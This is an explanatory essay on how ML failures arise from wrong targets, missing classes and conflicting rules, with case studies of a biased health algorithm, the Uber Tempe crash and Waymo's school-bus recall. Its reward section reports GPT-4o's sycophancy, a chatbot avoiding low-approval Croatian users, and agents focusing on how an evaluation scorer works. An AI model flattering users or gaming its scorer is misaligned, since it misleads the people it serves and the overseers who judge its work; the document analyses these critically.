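Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically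 selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and high blood pressure among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059.

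Both findings hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are just as ill. The difference is $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including difficulty keeping appointments because of transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

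Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs (an invented figure), and that two patients have four conditions each but one receives $1,800 less care. A perfect cost predictor would rank that patient lower, and the patient would need almost one more condition to reach the same score. The more accurately a real predictor estimates costs, the closer it gets to this ranking. When the researchers trained their own cost predictor on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7 per cent under the commercial score. The two shares come from somewhat different samples, but the comparison provides no evidence that fitting local costs more closely reduces the bias.

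The researchers then kept the patients, inputs and training method the same and changed only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
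| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict. The differences in performance were modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. An engineer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice of target was unimportant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

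Obermeyer and colleagues also calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. But this calculation used illnesses that the software would have had to predict, and with their best predictor the Black share was 26.7 per cent.

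The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often probably have more of those. It also doesn't show who would gain most from extra nursing; health systems assume that the sickest patients would. Cost would have been the right target for an insurer drawing up a budget, but it was an error here because the stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

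### No class for what occurs

A classifier with a fixed list of classes usually computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the *n* classes on its list, so no probability is left for "something else", even when the picture shows something that isn't on the list.

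One picture that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed shows a chinchilla, which the model classified as a hamster. ImageNet has no chinchilla class. About 14 per cent of the 378 mistakes that remained after their review involved an object that resembled the predicted class but belonged to no ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8 per cent of ImageNet's pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, so any class a model predicts for them is wrong, even if it matches the label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, puts the share of such pictures at about 5 per cent.

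Some benchmark questions have no right answer in the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* proposes changing some of MedCalc's faulty answers to "N/A" and telling models that they may abstain. Without that option, a model gets no credit for rightly declining to calculate a score but might get credit for guessing.

Sometimes people discover a gap in the list of classes only when they try to apply it. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether to label toy guns as guns, and the team introduced a separate mark for toys, drawings and other imitations. The same question arises when labelling data for a school gun detector with only two classes. If the labellers count toys as guns, even a flawless detector will send an alert about a water pistol. If they don't, the detector has to distinguish toys from real weapons, which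 may be impossible in a grainy picture.

The list of behaviours that engineers think to test can have gaps too. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. He writes that probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. This robot would meet a set of requirements that covered only moving robots. The results were far worse in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman. Uber's engineers had made no provision in the car's software for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

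Adding an "other" class helps only to a degree, because the model needs examples of it and nobody can collect images of everything outside the listed classes. Engineers can also have the system abstain when its highest probability is low, but a chinchilla may look enough like a hamster that the system assigns "hamster" a high probability. Hollander observes that gaps in a specification are obvious once found, although nobody could have listed them all beforehand.

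### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes and no single correct reply. Its developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The signals and their relative weights form the objective. If they favour the wrong replies, a model that learns well will reliably produce those replies.

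OpenAI publicly described one example from spring 2025 in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI said the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

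OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal measures whether a user liked one reply at the time. It is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

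To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the older signals rate a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal rates them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At two fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The order flips at a weight of about 29 per cent, even though the ratings stay the same. OpenAI published no weights, so nobody outside the company can say how close the real balance was.

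The update also did well on most standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it partly repeated the fault in the reward. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

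The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but not that the thumbs signal did. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and it thought that changes which had each looked beneficial might have caused the behaviour in combination.

Hollander lists a related case, in which a chatbot stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users tended to be more negative than American ones. He cites only a social media post, but the mechanism is plausible, since a model rewarded for approval can raise its score by avoiding users who rarely approve. Agents on long tasks may also focus on how they are scored. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how its scorer worked.

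### Requirements that conflict

Two requirements can each be reasonable even though neither should always take priority over the other. For example, a driverless car may be required to keep off the pavement and to make way for ambulances. If the pavement rule always comes first, the car will block an ambulance in a narrow street even when the pavement is empty. If the ambulance rule always comes first, the car will drive onto the pavement even when it is full of people. The error is in the specification, because a car that follows either order perfectly will still do the wrong thing in one of these situations.

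Engineers usually respond to conflicting rules by adding exceptions. Hollander's slides include the unfinished rule "Don't drive on sidewalk, except …", and he says that most of the complexity in checking an automated vehicle comes from context and special cases. Each exception can then conflict with another rule. Waymo's recall over school buses may partly reflect such a conflict, since a car that has to stop for a bus also has to avoid obstructing traffic.

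The other common solution is to weight the requirements instead of ranking them. Engineers decide how much of one to give up for more of the other, and some of the resulting faults show up only in statistics. Hollander calls these "tradeoff bugs" and gives the example of a car whose near-collisions per kilometre in typical San Francisco traffic rise by 30 per cent from one week to the next. Perhaps no single near-collision broke a rule. Whether the new version is defective depends on what it gained in exchange, such as fewer sudden stops that could cause rear-end crashes.

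When a system learns from examples, its specification can contain a conflict that nobody wrote down. Hollander describes the initial specification of many driving systems as, in effect, an instruction to imitate good human drivers but drive even more safely. Where good drivers routinely take a small risk, such as edging into a busy junction, the car cannot both imitate them and drive more safely than they do.

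Chatbots face similar conflicts. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account of the GPT-4o episode that qualities such as being useful or supportive can have unintended side effects, and that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. One user who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan may want encouragement, while another may want the truth. More information about the user can settle some of these cases. In others, people disagree about what should come first, as detectives and the people whose photos are in a police gallery might disagree about the threshold for face search, and engineers can't resolve that disagreement by collecting more data.

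### The objection that every error is a specification error

A sceptic could argue that every misclassification is a specification error. When a detector flags a crisp bag, somebody can always reply that its makers should have covered crisp bags in the specification. The reply has some force, because if the data set serves as the specification, as Kroll and Berzins suggest, then any gap in the data is a gap in the specification, and no model ever simply gets something wrong.

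Programmers have long faced a version of this problem. In Petricek's classroom dialogue, one pupil divides programming errors into slips, such as typing errors; failures, in which the programmer encodes a sound idea badly; and mistakes in thinking through the specification itself. Another pupil notices that the category of failures disappears if programmers treat their tests as the specification, because every error that is not a slip is then a mistake in the tests, which should have covered it.

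Misclassifications and specification errors can still be distinguished by which change would remove them. An error is a misclassification if more or better data for the same target would remove it, and a specification error if only a different target, class set or rule would.

More training data can correct some errors, but not those caused by a wrong target or a missing class. More photographs of crumpled bags, labelled under the existing instructions, could well teach a detector to ignore them. More photographs could also correct a model that has learnt a shortcut, such as a hand position that happened to accompany guns in its training pictures. But more records of medical spending would only have improved predictions of spending, the target that led a model to rank sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones. More photographs of chinchillas would not help a classifier that has no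 chinchilla class.

If wrong labels are random slips, the specification was sound and correcting them only improves the data. But when the labelling procedure would produce the same wrong answer again, relabelling helps only after someone changes the procedure, which changes what the model has to learn. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their test sets were primarily systematic. Volkov and colleagues make the related point that a majority vote among labellers reduces random errors but leaves shared biases in place.

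The diagnosis of an error such as Google Translate's "Mordor" depends on which repairs would work, whichever one the company chooses. This answers the objection of one of Petricek's pupils that the verdict should not depend on how Google repaired the error. Experiments can show which repairs would work. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target, and the disparity shrank. Google's engineers could have added a large amount of ordinary Ukrainian text and checked whether "Mordor" went away. If it had, the error would have been in how well the program had learnt to translate. If the joke was so common online that any faithful sample would contain it, then imitating online usage was the wrong target for a translator.

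An error may have several possible fixes. More pictures would help with crisp bags, and so might a rule that two cameras must agree before the software sends an alert. By the test above, the error is still a misclassification, because more data alone would have fixed it. An engineer may still prefer to change the rule, because nobody can photograph every object a teenager might hold.

Neither further training nor a new target will correct an error if the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the object. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* includes an object for which the reviewed answer is 19 per cent "cup", 7 per cent "bottle" and 73 per cent "can't solve". In such cases, the system needs a better view of the object or an option to answer "don't know".

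## Two driving failures traced step by step

The harm from a misclassification depends on what the rest of the system does with it. US authorities have published enough about two failures of self-driving cars to trace this. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car kept changing how it classified a woman crossing the road, then hit and killed her. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses, then drove past them while their stop arms were still out.

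### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving a Volvo XC90 north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

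The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".

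| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
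| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
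| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### How the changes of class affected the predicted path

After classifying an object, the software predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane.

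Whenever the software changed the object's class, it discarded the tracking history. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied the goal for that class and predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car, although she had moved from the turning lanes into the left through lane by 3.9 seconds before impact.

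The software never assigned a goal to objects classed as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This explains why, 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the car's lane, it planned to steer around her on the right. That would have made sense if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right.

The software didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks either. It could still predict that one of them would cross the road, but only from their observed speed and direction, and only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

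This last choice was a specification error, because Uber knew that people crossed there and wanted its cars to cope with them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Uber therefore required its operators to handle jaywalkers but left this requirement out of its software's goals.

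### The second of suppressed braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted a collision. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a change in braking force faster than 5 m/s³. To guard against false alarms, Uber had designed the software to hold off braking in an emergency for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.

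The design relied on the operator to act during the one second in which the software deliberately did nothing, but she heard no alert when that second began. If the hazard was still there when it ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

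The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression can be technically reasonable, since a system under development will produce false alarms. It criticised combining suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften an impact. The Volvo could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, well above the limit Uber had set for its software.

A car that starts at 45 mph and stays within both of Uber's limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at full speed. If the system had correctly predicted the woman's path at least about 2.1 seconds before impact, the car could therefore have stopped in time within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 22 metres left. If it had begun braking at once, within the same limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later set a higher limit, 20 m/s³, on how quickly braking could build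 up. With that change, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes.

Removing the suppression alone would have helped only a little, because the prediction was wrong during the seconds when gentle braking would still have been enough.

### Whether a correct label would have been enough

A correct label could have helped only if it had lasted. If the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian for only an instant, it would have discarded her tracking history at that moment and assigned her no goal, so it would presumably have predicted again that she was stationary. If it had classified her as a pedestrian from the first detection onwards, it would have kept her earlier positions, which showed her moving steadily across the road. The NTSB writes only that the software "might" then have predicted that she would cross.

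The report gives two explanations for why that label never appeared. One passage says the software did not classify her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. A later analysis says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them jaywalking as a goal, and it attributes the wrong classes to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits better with the rest of the report, which describes how the software handled people outside crosswalks whom it had classified as pedestrians.

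The software could have kept its tracking history without labelling her correctly, and a record that began 5.6 seconds before impact would have shown an object moving sideways towards the car's lane. But the software also used the goal it assigned to her class. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, even though it had a fraction of a second of history each time. The NTSB does not say how the software weighed history against goal, so it is unclear whether a longer history would have outweighed the wrong goal.

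Keeping the history looks like the more valuable of the two changes, because it would also protect people whom the software misclassifies in some new way. But nobody has published a test of either change on its own. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the classification, the tracking, the pedestrian goals and the emergency braking, so the result does not show which change mattered most.

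A much simpler safeguard, the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, might also have prevented her death. It could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard 2017 XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

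### The operator and the official cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

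The board also cited Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, poor supervision of its operators, and lack of adequate means of keeping them attentive as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also cited the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

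Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and braked immediately in an emergency, even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber also moved its own radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

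Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. This is mildly encouraging, but the cars were driving at up to 25 mph, so it is weak evidence on whether the original worry was justified at 45 mph, where the software has to judge hazards from further away.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and must stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars often responded correctly at first. The company described what happened next in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

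Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

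| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the fault: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period of the 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
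| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall took no cars off the road, since Waymo owns them all and had already updated them. Under the new software, keeping out of a priority vehicle's way no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also included unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

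Waymo at first explained the Atlanta incident differently. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that approached the bus from a side street on its right. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing the stop arm, while children were getting off on the right. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That would be a failure of perception, whereas the recall report describes a failure of prediction and priorities. The angle may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car continued past the left side of the bus, where the arm was extended.

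The Atlanta incident took place on 22 September, the same date as Waymo's first known event, but neither document identifies the two as the same incident. The car in Waymo's account slowed to 5 mph, while the one in NHTSA's account stopped.

### The dispute over the fix

By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during its pick-up and drop-off hours. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025),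 Waymo answered that recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). This may be true, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses. But the law requires every driver to stop, so a car that passes stopped buses less often than human drivers do is still breaking the law when it passes one.

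The district counted at least five violations after Waymo told it a fix was in place, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. That delay cannot explain what happened in January.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

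The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it, and there were no crashes.

The agent misclassified the scene, and the car acted on the answer. The car's decision depended on a single yes or no about the bus, so one wrong answer was enough to let it proceed. A different rule could have kept it stationary, such as requiring a second person to confirm a "no" whenever the car's cameras showed a possible stop arm. That rule would also leave some cars waiting unnecessarily behind parked buses.

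The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, what the car software's confidence level was, or whether the car would have remained stopped without an answer. The board is still investigating this incident and the others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not determined a probable cause.

### NHTSA's recall query

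On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall query investigates whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy defective. The agency closed its earlier evaluation and said that most of the incidents it identified there happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix.

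Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A lack of citations does not show that there were no violations, because a citation requires somebody to record the car and an authority to issue the penalty. Waymo had also said in the recall report that the fault had caused no collisions, but that statement dates from December 2025.

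A "majority" of incidents after the fix is hard to interpret without their dates. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November, and nearly 51 more weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose that 60 per cent of the incidents came after the fix. If they were spread over the whole 51 weeks, the weekly number fell by nearly three quarters. If they all happened by the end of March, which would fit with Waymo's statement about citations, the weekly number fell by less than a third over that period. School holidays and changes in the number of cars would alter both figures. Bot Mutiny reports that the total count is hidden, so the public cannot do the real calculation.

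Even if the problem continued, that would also not prove that this fix failed. The fix changed what the cars do when they seem to be holding up a priority vehicle. It would not have prevented the 12 January incident if the car moved only because of the agent's answer. NHTSA says it will try to identify what caused the later incidents.

### Perception, prediction, rule or supervision

All four of these descriptions fit the Tempe crash. The software misclassified the woman, predicted the wrong path for her, and followed rules that did not account for jaywalkers and that delayed braking, while the operator was watching her phone. Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own emergency braking could probably have prevented the crash. So even when one change would have prevented an accident, its absence is not necessarily the sole cause.

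The NTSB named the operator as the probable cause but addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators, and Uber. None of them was for a better classifier. The board expected a system under development to misclassify things and faulted Uber for not managing the consequences.

The behaviour that led to Waymo's recall is harder to classify as either a prediction error or a specification error. With perfect predictions, a car would have recognised that a bus loading children was not trying to move, and would not have pulled away to make way for it. But if the car correctly predicted that it was blocking an ambulance behind it, it could still have driven past the children under the old priorities. Better prediction would therefore have made the fault rarer without removing it. Waymo treated the fault as a specification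 error by changing the priorities, although it had appeared only after a change to the predictions.

Supervision failed in opposite ways in the two cities. In Tempe, the operator did not correct the software, whereas in Austin, a car that had stopped correctly committed a violation after the remote agent answered it. To find the cause of each incident after Waymo's fix, investigators need to know whether the car recognised the bus and its signals, whether it predicted that it was in another vehicle's way, and whether a person told it to go. A recall can fix a bad priority in the software, but it would not improve the judgement of a remote agent in Michigan.

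## How these errors differ from conventional software bugs

Waymo traced its school-bus fault to one software release and corrected it with another, as a company would with an ordinary bug. Many misclassifications cannot be traced this way. Engineers can check every line of a program and find that each does what its author intended, yet the detector may still mistake a harmless object for a gun. Specialists disagree about whether to call that a bug, and their answers affect what engineers test for and whom people hold responsible.

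### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) describes how computer systems go wrong as a chain of faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong number in memory. An error can then cause a failure, which occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Many faults never lead to a failure, because a fault is dormant until some input or condition activates it, and an error can disappear before it affects the output.

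Not everyone uses the words this way. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) calls the mistake in the code an error and the abnormal behaviour it produces a fault.

The invented gun detector receives each colour picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light in that order. Suppose a programmer replaces the code that loads the camera frames, and the new code supplies the blue grid first and the red grid last. This is an easy mistake to make because common image libraries use different orders. An orange pixel with the values 230, 120 and 30 now reaches the model as 30, 120 and 230, which is blue. The model has not changed, but it learned from pictures with normal colours, so it now misses 25 guns in 100 instead of 10.

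In this example, the fault is the new loading code, the error is the swapped red and blue grids in memory, and each extra gun the system misses is a failure. At night the cameras record in grey, so every pixel's red and blue values are equal and swapping them changes nothing. The fault is therefore dormant until morning.

Suppose the loading code is correct and a pupil carries a folded black music stand past a camera. The model gives the picture a score of 0.93, and the software reports a gun. The false alarm is the failure, and the score is at least part of the error. The fault is harder to identify. Perhaps the training pictures included no music stands, but no collection can include everything. A huge number of the model's parameters contributed to the score, and the same parameters give the right answer for most other pictures. People also chose a threshold below 0.93 and decided that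 an alert could bring armed police.

A change to any of these could have prevented the alarm. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which leaves room for judgement about which cause matters. They also treat a component's failure as a fault in the system that contains it. On that view, the model's wrong answer is the fault in the school's alert system, and engineers can ask why the system let it reach the police.

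### From report to repair

An engineer investigating either failure can save the picture and run it again. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook by Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University, notes that most trained models have no random element in use, so both failures will normally recur. The colour fault also affects almost any colourful picture, but the music stand might score 0.93 in one frame and 0.40 in the next, after the pupil has turned slightly. The engineer needs many more pictures to learn whether the detector has trouble with all music stands or only with this one in afternoon light.

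To locate the colour fault, the engineer can load one picture with the old code and the new code and compare the numbers. They differ before the model runs, and putting the grids back in order restores the old scores. But this is easy only for someone who already suspects the loading code. The program doesn't crash, the grids are the right size, and the scores still lie between 0 and 1, so the detector just looks mediocre. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that low accuracy typically arises from a combination of the data, the training code and the software library. Errors can also grow or fade as they pass through the system, which makes the fault harder to locate.

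Retraining the model on pictures from the new loading code would probably restore its accuracy, since a model can learn from blue-first pictures just as well. But nobody would have found the mistake, and the detector would get worse again if somebody later corrected the order.

Agile Scientific's company blog post *Functional but unsafe machine learning* (2021) describes a similar mistake with geological measurements. Developers train a model on gamma-ray readings rescaled to run from about −3 to +3. In production, they forget to rescale the readings and give the model a value of 75, and it still returns a number.

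No faulty line of code caused the music-stand alarm, because the computer carried out every step of the calculation correctly. The engineer can cover parts of the picture to see which ones raise the score, and may find that the long black tubes matter most. That would suggest what the training pictures lacked.

The repairs differ as well. Reordering the grids takes one line of code and corrects the colours in every picture. For the music stand, the engineer could add pictures of stands labelled "no gun" and retrain, raise the threshold, or require a matching detection from a second camera. Retraining changes parameters that the model also uses for other objects, so the model may misclassify pictures it used to get right, and raising the threshold will make it miss more guns.

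To keep the colour fault from coming back, a programmer can write a short automatic test that loads a pure red picture and checks that the first grid holds high values and the third holds zeros. The test passes or fails, and it can run before every release. For the music stand, the engineer has to measure how often the system raises a false alarm. If 200 new pictures of music stands produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). This limit holds only if the pictures are a random sample of the stands that pass the cameras.

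| | Conventional bug (swapped colours) | Misclassification by correct code (music stand) |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The loading code must supply red, green and blue in that order | Labelled examples, and perhaps a permitted error rate |
| Means of knowing the right answer | Compare the output with the specification | Ask a person to look at the picture |
| Location of the cause | A line of code | Spread over the parameters and the training data |
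| Reproducibility | The same picture fails again, and so do many others | The same picture fails again, but a similar one may not |
| Visibility of the failure | No crash, only lower accuracy | No crash, and the alert looks like a correct one |
| What a fix guarantees | Right colours in every picture that the repaired code loads | A lower error rate on pictures like those in the test |

### How often the cause is ordinary code

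Morovati and colleagues studied real bugs in systems that contain machine learning. They narrowed 447,948 GitHub projects down to 40 genuine applications, then read a sample of 386 problem reports and repairs. Of these, 158 did not concern real bugs, often because a user had misunderstood something or given too little information. Of the 228 real bugs, 109 (48 per cent) affected a machine-learning component and 119 affected another part of the software, such as the display of results.

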